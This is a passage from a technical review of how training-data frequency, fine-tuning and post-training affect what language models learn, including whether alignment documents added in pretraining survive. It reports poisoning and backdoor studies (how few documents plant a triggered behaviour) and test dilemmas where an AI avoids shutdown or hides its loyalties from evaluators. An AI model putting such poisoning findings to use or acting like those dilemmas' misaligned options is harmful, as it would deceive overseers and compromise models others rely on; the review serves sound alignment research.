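If each fact has to reach a certain frequency to be learned, a developer who can't raise the mixing ratio can drop some facts so that the rest appear more often. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-weight model and 1.28 million biographies. Without subsampling, accuracy stayed near zero even at a ratio of 30%, which was high enough to damage the model's general abilities. Accuracy rose to 24% when they kept a random 25% of the biographies, 37% when they kept 50%, and 40% when they kept 56%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy fell back to nearly zero because each biography was again too rare.

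The other remedy is to state the same facts in fewer tokens. The experiment continued the pretraining of an existing model with real Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people at a fixed ratio of 10%, and added short entries containing only a name, birth date and occupation. When the entries amounted to 10% of the original biographies' tokens, the model learned 4 times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many.

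*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) provides further support for dropping facts. Its method uses the training loss to select data, to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies. A 110-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia text selected this way memorized 1.3 times as many facts as with standard training, matching a model more than ten times its size trained on the full dataset.

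### How far the two results conflict

The shares in the two papers measure different things. Every document that Souly and colleagues planted taught the same behaviour, so each one repeated it. Gu and colleagues divided their 20% among 320,000 people. The capacity argument depends on how often a single item recurs. The table compares the two experiments on that basis, with intervals calculated from the published figures.

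| Model size (weights) | What the model had to learn | One exposure every | Total exposures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | A biography, at a 20% ratio | 160 million tokens | about 3,000 | Almost nothing |
| 70 million | A biography, at a 45% ratio | 70 million tokens | about 450 | 58% accuracy |
| 600 million | A triggered behaviour | 48 million tokens | 250 | Learned |
| 13 billion | A triggered behaviour | 1 billion tokens | 250 | Learned |
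| 13 billion | A triggered behaviour | 2.6 billion tokens | 100 | Not learned |

The triggered behaviour appeared more often in the 600-million-weight model's training data than any one biography did in the small model's. It appeared less often in the 13-billion-weight model's data, but larger models can learn rarer things. In the 70-million-weight model, accuracy began to rise at a ratio of 30%, or one exposure about every 107 million tokens. Extending the measured power law to 13 billion weights lowers the required frequency by a factor of about 400, to one exposure every 44 billion tokens. On this estimate, all of Souly and colleagues' models were well above the threshold, in the range where the number of exposures matters. The 100 documents were above it too, so they probably failed for another reason, such as too few weight updates.

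This reconciliation is an inference that extends a law about facts to a different kind of learning and a much larger model, but it can be tested. A fixed number of documents should keep working if the corpus and the model grow together, as they did in Souly and colleagues' main experiments, but should eventually fail if only the corpus grows. For the 600-million-weight model, the estimated threshold is one exposure every 1.3 billion tokens. The 250 documents would fall below it after roughly 300 billion tokens, about 26 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Souly and colleagues trained on at most twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount.

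Gu and colleagues also found thresholds for single procedures, such as calculating the slope of a line through two points and finding the largest of 30 numbers. The models solved problems they had never seen, so they must have learned the procedures. This is evidence against a simpler reconciliation, that a single pattern needs almost no capacity and so thresholds apply only to large collections of unrelated facts. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) makes a similar distinction between transferable rules, which cover many cases, and atomic facts.

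Still, a simple procedure apparently has a much lower threshold than the biographies did. The 70-million-weight model reached 60% accuracy on new lists of numbers after fewer than 3,500 different examples, which made up about 0.01% of the mixture, while the biographies had needed 30% or more.

### What a larger model adds

The capacity argument describes what an ideal learner would end up with but not how training gets there. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied the training process and came closest to testing the reconciliation. They began with simple networks trained on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some common and some rare. They proved a result that resembles the knapsack argument, that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the greatest utility, or the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to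 solving it.

However, the small networks did learn a little about the rare task each time it appeared in training. Updates from common tasks then erased that learning before the rare task appeared again. Larger networks mastered the common tasks more completely, so those tasks produced weaker gradients and erased less. What a larger network learned from one exposure remained until the next and could accumulate.

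Huang and colleagues then pretrained language models of 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted examples of two invented tasks, comparing and adding arbitrary tokens, at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned tasks that appeared much less often, and could handle cases withheld from training. In a 20-million-weight model, gradients from ordinary text often pointed, more or less by chance, along the direction that mattered for the inserted task, while in a 1-billion-weight model they were almost at right angles to it.

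The models also learned the task less well when the researchers inserted the same total number of examples in larger but less frequent bunches. This fits the forgetting curves for single texts, but forgetting can't fully explain the biography results. At a 20% ratio, each biography appeared once every 160 million tokens in the 70-million-weight model's training data. Zuo and colleagues found that a model of similar size still had most of its advantage on web text after about that many tokens. Competition for capacity may explain the rest.

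These experiments show that even a single rule can be too rare for a small model. They don't separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their share, because a lower frequency also meant fewer examples in total. Huang and colleagues also did not test heavily overtrained models, where the two effects should be easiest to tell apart.

*Hubble* separates the effects of number and share for memorized text. Wei and colleagues put the same texts, with the same number of copies of each, into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-weight model memorized less in the longer run on nearly every test, probably because it had more time to forget between copies. So at a fixed model size the share mattered, and its effect was gradual. The 8-billion-weight model also needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the 1-billion-weight model did.

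Released models show the same two influences. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. For 16 models from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, model size and the number of published works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose by about 0.22 with ten times as many weights in the Llama family, and by about 0.08 with ten times as many publications across the four families.

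There was no sharp threshold here either, but one wouldn't expect one, because a topic includes many facts, some famous and some obscure, and models would cross the thresholds for individual facts one after another as they grew. Gu and colleagues suggest the same about mixed collections such as Wikipedia.

### Harder behaviours need more examples

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more data. Later work on fine-tuning suggests they do. In 161 runs, *SilentCall* (2026) found that models never learned a more complex triggered behaviour, involving an agent's use of tools, from fewer than 750 examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. The behaviour became common from about 1,000 examples, and their share of the data had no consistent relation to success.

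The condition that triggers the behaviour can also vary in complexity. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) varied the number of phrases that all had to be present, from one to ten. With nine phrases, some runs failed to learn the condition from 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one kind of behaviour with one easily recognized cue.

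Even for a given behaviour, the same number of examples can have very different effects depending on the rest of the fine-tuning data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 examples that linked a 19th-century persona to a particular user name. When trained on these examples alone, the model adopted the persona in at most 10% of its answers to that user. When they added 20,000 similar examples without the name or the persona, the rate rose to 72%, although the original examples then made up just 3% of the data.

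Clarke and colleagues suggest that the added examples work by providing a contrast. Without them, the model can't tell whether the persona goes with the name or with the task, since the name and task always occur together. General instruction data, which provides no such contrast, had no effect. The model still needed a minimum number of target examples. In a related experiment with 100,000 contrasting examples, it began to learn the behaviour only when there were about 500 target examples. Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

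When a developer is teaching values, this kind of contrast would be useful for a rule that should apply only in certain situations. But if all the honesty examples shared an incidental feature, such as a system prompt that the ordinary examples lacked, the model might learn to be honest only when that feature was present.

### Which case does a value resemble?

A constitution contains both kinds of material. Its specific provisions, such as which of two priorities comes first, are a bit like biographical details, because the model has to learn each one separately. A general tendency, such as admitting mistakes, can appear in every document in a dataset, as the triggered behaviour did.

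The example of 10 million tokens in a 15-trillion-token corpus shows how much this could matter. If the developer writes 10,000 stories that all show the same tendency, the tendency appears about once every 1.5 billion tokens. If the developer instead includes 285 copies of a constitution, a provision stated once in each copy appears about once every 53 billion tokens. For a 7-billion-weight model, extending the biography law gives a threshold of about one exposure every 20 billion tokens. The tendency would appear often enough to pass that threshold, but the provision would not. For a 70-billion-weight model, both would pass. The exact numbers are unreliable, but the contrast between one repeated lesson and many separate ones probably holds.

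A value is also harder to learn than a response to a trigger phrase. To admit a mistake, a model must recognize it, whether in accounts, a computer program or a medical summary, and no single phrase marks all these cases. The results on complex conditions suggest that learning to do this takes more varied examples, although none of those experiments taught a value.

The effect of added examples also depends on what else is in the corpus. Gu and colleagues' theory assumes that the biographies and the web text have no information in common, and ordinary text likewise contained nothing about how to respond to the trigger phrase. But ordinary text already bears on many values. A developer may therefore need to add fewer examples of honesty, while documents about accepting correction have to compete with stories of rebellious machines. In such a case, the documents' share of the data could matter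 even well above any capacity threshold, because the model is learning how likely each kind of behaviour is.

There is some evidence that the effect of inserted text on a model's preferences shrinks gradually as the text's share of the data falls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports experiments that inserted text favouring one of two entities and measured how often the model preferred that entity. For a 65-million-weight model, inserted text amounting to 0.1% of the tokens raised that rate by 18.6 percentage points over a clean control. The increase was 9.5 points at 0.01% and 3 points at 0.001%, which is about a sixth of the effect at 0.1%.

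We can't tell from those figures whether number or share was responsible, since the two changed together. Overall language quality, an even broader property than a preference, also changes gradually with the share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that corrupted text raised a model's perplexity on clean text roughly as a power of the corrupted share, with an exponent that depended on model size and training time.

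In the preference experiments, the effect on the base model was about the same at every model size. But after supervised fine-tuning, the 65-million-weight model kept about 40% of the effect, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%.

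## How much of what was learned earlier does fine-tuning erase?

In those preference experiments, supervised fine-tuning removed more than half of the inserted effect. But it doesn't remove everything a model has learned, since finished assistants still know grammar and geography. A simplified loss function helps explain why fine-tuning can overwrite some things and not others.

### A two-weight example

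Suppose that a model has only two weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and that its fine-tuning loss is quadratic:

loss = ½ *h*₁(θ₁ − *a*₁)² + ½ *h*₂(θ₂ − *a*₂)².

The weights θ₁ and θ₂ fit the fine-tuning data best at the values *a*₁ and *a*₂. The curvatures *h*₁ and *h*₂ determine how steeply the loss rises as each weight moves away from its best value. Each step of gradient descent with step size η changes θ₁ by −η*h*₁(θ₁ − *a*₁), which multiplies the distance between θ₁ and *a*₁ by 1 − η*h*₁.

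Now take a model trained on a small curated dataset and its matched control, and suppose that the dataset shifted each weight by δ. Both models go through the same fine-tuning. Because they head for the same *a*₁, that value cancels out of the difference between them, and after *n* steps the remaining difference in θ₁ is

δ × (1 − η*h*₁)^*n*.

If step size times curvature is 0.01, 500 fine-tuning steps leave 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of the earlier shift. If the curvature *h*₂ is zero, the fine-tuning data don't constrain θ₂, and its whole shift remains. If the data constrain a weight only weakly, so that the product is 0.0001, 500 steps leave about 95% of its shift.

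How much fine-tuning erases here depends on whether its data bear on what the dataset taught, not on how far it moves the two models. Post-training nearly closed the gap between the invented Harbour model and its control because it also taught models to report mistakes. Unrelated post-training would have left the gap open. A real model's weights can move in billions of directions, and a fine-tuning dataset probably constrains only a small fraction of them strongly.

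### Where real networks differ

In a real network, the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move, so a direction that is flat at the start of fine-tuning may not stay flat. AdamW also rescales gradients, so a weight with a tiny gradient can still receive a large update. Even if an earlier change to a weight survives fine-tuning, its effect on behaviour can disappear, because that effect depends on the other weights.

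The learning rate matters more than the quadratic example suggests. In that example, halving the step size and doubling the number of steps still leaves about 0.7%. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights at various learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. The models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had rotated further from the base model's.

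Rofin and colleagues examined single updates to find out why. As they lengthened an update, the representations drifted in proportion, but each increase in length improved the loss by less. Large steps therefore cause more drift for the same amount of learning. In a small simulated network, large steps also erased pretrained features that the new task didn't need. Those features would have survived unchanged in the quadratic example.

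At very low learning rates, real training comes to resemble the example. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 6-million-weight English models on Spanish. Below a certain learning rate, lowering it further no longer reduced forgetting and required proportionally more steps.

### Counting forgotten answers one by one

If a model forgets 100 answers and learns 100 others, its average score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers to the same questions before and after training. An answer that went from right to wrong counts as forgotten, and one that went from wrong to right counts as gained. The paper covers almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 public benchmarks.

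Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so a lucky guess before training and an unlucky one afterwards would look like forgetting. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among *k* options. For every *k* − 1 wrong guesses there should then be one lucky guess. If accuracy is *a*, lucky guesses make up (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) of all answers. Multiplying this by the error rate after training gives the expected share of false forgetting:

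(1 − *a*(before)) × (1 − *a*(after)) / (*k* − 1).

The expected share of false gains is the same. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of answers going from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the formula gives 0.2 × 0.3 / 3, or 2%. Subtracting this from both shares gives corrected figures of 13% forgotten and 3% gained.

| Starting model | Later training | Forgotten | Gained |
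|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Further pretraining on code | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Instruction tuning | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction tuning | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | SFT on reasoning traces (R1 Distill) | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reasoning training with reinforcement learning (QwQ) | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | SFT on a small reasoning dataset (LIMO) | 2.6% | 6.2% |
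| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | SFT on code reasoning (Nemotron) | 17.7% | 6.7% |
| A 32B reasoning model | Reinforcement learning (INTELLECT-2) | 1.3% | 1.4% |

These are percentages of all questions. As a share of earlier knowledge, the loss from instruction tuning was about 20% for the Llama model and about 9% for the 32-billion-weight Qwen model. Larger models generally forgot less. Most of the gains were in mathematics and logic. Narrow training data caused the most forgetting. The average score of the code model in the first row would have dropped by only a point or two, hiding most of the forgetting.

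The correction doesn't remove all noise, because the models' outputs were partly random. Harmon and colleagues suspect that training left INTELLECT-2 largely unchanged, so it gives a rough idea of how much noise remains in a large model.

Losses were often highest in a category labelled "culture", where the Llama model forgot 25%. That category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, so it is weak evidence about cultural knowledge in general.

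### Lost, or harder to elicit?

A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues gave the Qwen code models questions in a chat format, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal, but many had answered with a program, which sometimes contained the answer. They seemed to have forgotten much less when the prompt included a few worked examples showing the expected format. When the answer options were numbers, some reasoning models gave the number instead of the letter.

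Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) found in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that most of the decline after SFT was on tests where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematics or a refusal of a harmful request. Scores on tests with fixed answer options fell less. They suggest testing the same ability in both forms to distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that a model has trouble expressing.

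Even after fine-tuning, a model can still behave like its base model. When Marek and colleagues gave an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion weights only the token that marks the start of a text, it produced what looked like pretraining data, including the opening of a medical abstract and some Python code.

The same caution applies to gains. Harmon and colleagues attribute much of the improvement after instruction tuning to better elicitation of what the base model had already learned.

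A prompt that brings back what a model learned before fine-tuning is more useful for facts than for values, because the model has to act on its values without a special prompt.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after SFT and reinforcement learning, but the released models they compared differed in many other ways. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. The reinforcement learning reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. They varied the training settings across dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities.

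As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) achieved similar gains only with lower scores on those benchmarks. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp drop in those scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain differences in forgetting with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For answers given by one of the two models, it averages the logarithm of the ratio between the models' probabilities for each answer. In a small image-classification experiment, the divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. For the language models, the divergence explained 71%.

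Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence from the original model small because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, equally correct answer B 30% of the time, and a wrong answer 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their existing proportions, the model ends up giving A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Averaged over the new model's answers, the divergence is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11 nats. If the model is instead trained on an SFT dataset that contains only B, and ends up always giving B, the divergence is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. Both models always answer correctly, but the second has changed far more than the task required.

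Other experiments support the idea that the answers a model trains on matter more than the algorithm. SFT on the model's own correct answers behaved much like reinforcement learning. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

Whether SFT or reinforcement learning forgets less may depend on the initial model. In simulations with simple distributions, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that SFT can forget less when the initial model has a single peak, or preferred kind of answer. Reinforcement learning forgets less when there are several peaks, which is probably closer to a language model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a two-peak case, the learning signal that disturbs the old peak shrinks exponentially as the peaks move apart. However, the proof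 assumes a target that explicitly includes the old behaviour.

Two other papers explore why some demonstrations cause more forgetting than others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on demonstrations from a larger Qwen model forgot much less than a Gemma model trained on the same demonstrations. The Qwen model also outscored the models trained with reinforcement learning on one difficult science test. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a simple classifier, that perfectly correct demonstrations can still cause forgetting if the model also has to fit their style. Both results fit the idea that forgetting depends on how much the demonstrations differ from what the model would have written.

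Joshi and colleagues dispute that SFT has to cause so much forgetting. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The model trained with the gentler combination scored only 1 percentage point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on earlier abilities. In another experiment, well-tuned SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so the two groups may disagree because they tried different ones.

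The difference between the methods sometimes remained even after careful tuning. On American bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raised the model's score by 23 points but lowered its score on earlier abilities by 10. A method that trains the model on its own outputs, guided by the demonstrations, raised the bar exam score by 27 points and lowered the score on earlier abilities by 5.

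Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) also challenge the KL explanation in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. They trained the same 3-billion-weight Qwen model on science questions. After reinforcement learning, the model had a larger KL divergence than after SFT, yet it kept more of its earlier abilities. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that the base model had used for the task, compared with 52% after SFT.

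This doesn't directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured the divergence on the earlier tasks instead of the new one. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so they compared SFT alone with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

The experiments suggest that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning by default, but that using a low learning rate and demonstrations close to the model's own style can remove much of the difference. A large supervised stage on demonstrations written by a very different model would probably erase more of what a model learned from a small early dataset than reinforcement learning on mathematics would, unless the reward favoured behaviour that conflicts with the dataset.

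### Longer pretraining can mean more forgetting

Longer pretraining can improve a base model yet make it worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after instruction tuning, the 3-trillion-token version did about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the 2.3-trillion-token version, and only about as well as one pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

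This effect did not appear in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 21 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of that size but 150 times the optimal amount for the smaller model, so the larger models may not have trained long enough to show it.

In experiments with models of 15 million to 90 million weights, Springer and colleagues found that fine-tuning at the same learning rate did more damage to models that had been pretrained on more tokens. Adding the same amount of random noise to the weights also damaged these models more. A lower learning rate could reduce the damage from fine-tuning, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

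They also analysed a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². If noise of variance γ² is then added to every weight, the learned feature adds at least 2*d*γ²σ to the loss, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. Learning a feature weaker than 2*d*γ² therefore makes the loss after the noise higher than it would have been without that feature.

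Rofin and colleagues trace the fragility to the learning rate, η, in pretraining. In the quadratic example, each step multiplies the distance from the best value by 1 − η*h*, where *h* is the curvature. If η*h* exceeds 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, so training can't settle where the curvature is above 2/η. In neural networks, the curvature often drifts towards that limit during training. When developers lower the learning rate late in pretraining, the limit rises and the model can move into regions of higher curvature, where the same change in the weights raises the loss more.

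SmolLM3 and Apertus allow a test because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Estimated curvature stayed steady until the rate fell, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. In a more controlled test, Marek and colleagues pretrained 6-million-weight models to the same loss at different learning rates. Those pretrained at higher rates forgot less.

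In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, longer pretraining runs produced more fragile models even though every run ended at a learning rate of zero, so the final learning rate can't be the whole explanation. However, longer runs spend more updates at low rates, which may account for some of the added fragility.

Limited capacity probably also contributes. Marek and colleagues compared two small models, one pretrained on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. As a form of replay, they penalized changes in each model's predictions on text it had generated. The first model could then learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could not. Capacity isn't the only cause, since Joshi and colleagues saw severe forgetting even in a 14-billion-weight model at high learning rates.

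### Why some concepts fade more than others

Forgetting also varies within a single model. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took facts about 1,000 real concepts, such as what a dog can do, and replaced the concepts' names with invented ones. They trained four models of up to 8 billion weights on these facts and then on unrelated biographies. They measured learning and forgetting by changes in the score a model gave to the correct answer.

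Some concepts faded much more than others, and those the model had learned most strongly tended to lose the most. This doesn't necessarily make strong learning a disadvantage, because the largest gains would also show the largest losses if every concept lost the same fraction of its gain, as in the quadratic example. Gain and loss are also both calculated from the score between the stages, so any noise in that score makes them appear related.

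Yao and colleagues also mapped the connections inside each model that mattered most for a concept. Concepts whose connections formed denser, more centralized networks tended to show both more learning and more forgetting, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5.

Similar concepts interfered with each other during joint training, which is a different effect from later forgetting. When the 8-billion-weight model learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.78, compared with 0.89 alongside the 100 least similar. If this interference extends to values, a constitution with many closely related provisions may be harder to teach than one whose provisions are easy to tell apart.

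Earlier learning can also help with later tasks. Training first on category relationships, such as a dog being a kind of animal, improved later learning of synonyms and antonyms by 64%.

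## Do values taught through documents before post-training survive it?

The evidence on fine-tuning so far has mostly concerned facts and skills. Values differ in that a base model already has expectations about how AI systems behave, which it learns from web text that includes many stories of rebellious machines. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) calls these expectations the alignment prior and defines it as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt asks it to act as a particular persona. If a model is told in a prompt that it is an AI and picks the harmful option in 45 of 100 dilemmas, that 45% is a rough measure of its prior for the AI persona. Its prior for a ship's captain could be quite different.

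Post-training starts from this prior, so a developer might try to improve it beforehand by training the model on documents about AI systems that behave well. Post-training may then weaken or erase the improvement.

### One percent of the training data

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They varied the text about AI between models. To measure the prior, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 dilemmas based on writing about AI safety. Each dilemma offers two actions, and the misaligned one is tempting because it would help the AI achieve almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown. In one dilemma, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators.

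For 2,671 of the dilemmas, other language models wrote documents about an AI in a similar situation. On average, the AI takes the aligned action in about 2,800 documents per dilemma and the misaligned action in about as many. The documents imitate research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers generated no documents for the remaining 1,503 dilemmas, which came from a textbook, so that they could test whether the effect carried over to new questions.

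One model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of aligned documents, about 1% of its data, spread through pretraining and midtraining. A second trained on the same amount of misaligned documents. For the third, a keyword filter removed most text about AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the corpus. The control trained on ordinary, unfiltered text.

As a base model, the control chose the misaligned action in 45% of the dilemmas that had matching documents. Misaligned documents raised the rate to 51%, filtering lowered it to 31%, and aligned documents lowered it to 9%. Adding good examples therefore reduced misaligned choices much more than removing bad ones did. On the textbook dilemmas, aligned documents lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while misaligned documents made no difference.

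All the models then went through the same post-training, which followed the Olmo 3 recipe without reinforcement learning. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on about 260,000 pairs of answers. When a system prompt told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the control 34%. On the textbook dilemmas, the figures were 7% and 31%. Without a system prompt, the gap on the original dilemmas was 22 points, down from 36 before post-training, so about 60% of the effect survived.

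Part of that shrinkage came from the aligned model getting slightly worse, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues blame a mismatch in subject. The safety examples in post-training mainly concern toxic content and dangerous requests from users, while the documents concern deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The mismatch probably also helped the documents' effect last, as in the two-weight example, so a developer whose post-training addressed power-seeking might find a smaller gap.

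Two released models give some idea of what post-training can do without these documents. With the same system prompt, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 7B chose the misaligned action 13% of the time and its older OLMo 2 7B 8%, slightly less than the model with aligned documents. The OLMo models differ from Tice and colleagues' models in too many ways to serve as controls, but their results show that a model can score low on this test without a special document set.

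Before post-training, the models trained on aligned documents also scored lower on questionnaires for manipulativeness and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the personality differences. The effect on the dilemmas was more durable, and held through another 728 million tokens of fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code. An early draft had reported that some models moved back towards their base-model behaviour under such training, but this larger test did not reproduce that. All four models were susceptible to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general, and the documents gave no protection against it.

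### Throughout, in midtraining or at the end

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents late. They trained some models on 500 million tokens of them spread through midtraining, a tenth of the amount used in the first models' pretraining. They trained others on the same 500 million tokens after midtraining, in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens that was half these documents and half replay. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action in the dilemmas that had matching documents.

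| Documents | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| None, and text about AI filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned, in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned, at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
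| Misaligned, in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned, at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Aligned documents added at the end worked almost as well as ten times as many spread throughout, 15.2% against 13.2%. This helps developers, because adding documents to an existing base model costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining again would. The result is weaker evidence about timing, because the amount of text and the mixing ratio also changed. The documents made up 1% of midtraining but half of the extra stage, which may be why the same 500 million tokens did so much better there. Other studies have tested timing more directly. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that values introduced from the first token held up better than values introduced only in midtraining.

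The base model's misalignment rate was a poor predictor of the finished model's. Before post-training, the model given aligned documents in midtraining had a rate of 6%, compared with 9% for the model given them throughout. After post-training, the first model's rate was 11 points higher than the second's, so a developer who tested only the base models would have chosen the wrong one.

Misaligned documents spread throughout training made the base model slightly worse than the control, but after post-training it was clearly better, at 27% against the control's 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that sees a lot of bad behaviour early represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to target. That doesn't explain all the results. The same kind of documents added late had the opposite effect, leaving the finished models at about 45%. The model that saw them throughout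 had also improved sharply in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, before any safety training and while it was still receiving misaligned documents. The researchers say they have no clear explanation.

This result also affects the comparison between training stages. The misaligned documents match the aligned ones in subject, style and quantity, so comparing the two isolates the effect of how the AI in the documents behaves. The finished models differed by 14 points when the documents appeared throughout, 20 when they appeared in midtraining and about 30 when they came at the end. Late documents therefore looked the most durable by this measure, although early ones did when compared with the ordinary control.

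### How much the 6.9-billion-weight models can show

Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and the researchers trained only one per condition. Their error bars therefore cover different wordings of the prompt but not chance differences between training runs. The control is also a closer match for the late-document models, which branched off from its pretraining checkpoint. The models with documents throughout had a separate pretraining run with the data in a different order.

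The loss of general ability is uncertain for the same reason. Across seven benchmarks, the average score fell from 49% for the control to 45% with aligned documents throughout and 47% with aligned documents added late. With aligned documents throughout, accuracy fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physics, but instruction-following did not change. Misaligned documents throughout lowered the everyday physics score just as much, so the loss probably doesn't come from teaching good behaviour in particular.

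The two-choice format raises a less obvious problem. Small models often favour whichever option comes first. Tice and colleagues therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which prevents the bias from favouring one action but pulls the score towards 50%. Suppose a model answers by position in a share *b* of the questions, and in the rest chooses the misaligned action at a rate *m*. Its measured rate is then

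*b*/2 + (1 − *b*) × *m*.

If *b* is 50% and *m* is 20%, the measured rate is 35%, even though the model prefers the misaligned action only 20% of the time when it responds to the content. The control had the strongest position bias of these models, both before and after post-training. Some of its apparent misalignment may therefore be inconsistency, and some of the documents' benefit may come from teaching the model to tell the two options apart.

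The documents were also unusually close to the test. The researchers had them written from the test's own dilemmas, with about 2 million tokens per dilemma. Testing on the textbook dilemmas guards against memorized answers, but those dilemmas have the same format as the originals and many of the same themes. Documents less closely tied to the test did much worse. One such set was 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten with kind and reliable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion. This may be partly because many of the tokens in long stories go to plot and scenery.

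A 1% share is also large, about 15,000 times the share in the earlier example of 10 million tokens in a 15-trillion-token corpus. The late-stage result is closer to what a developer with a small dataset could do, but it still took 50 times as much text as that example.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

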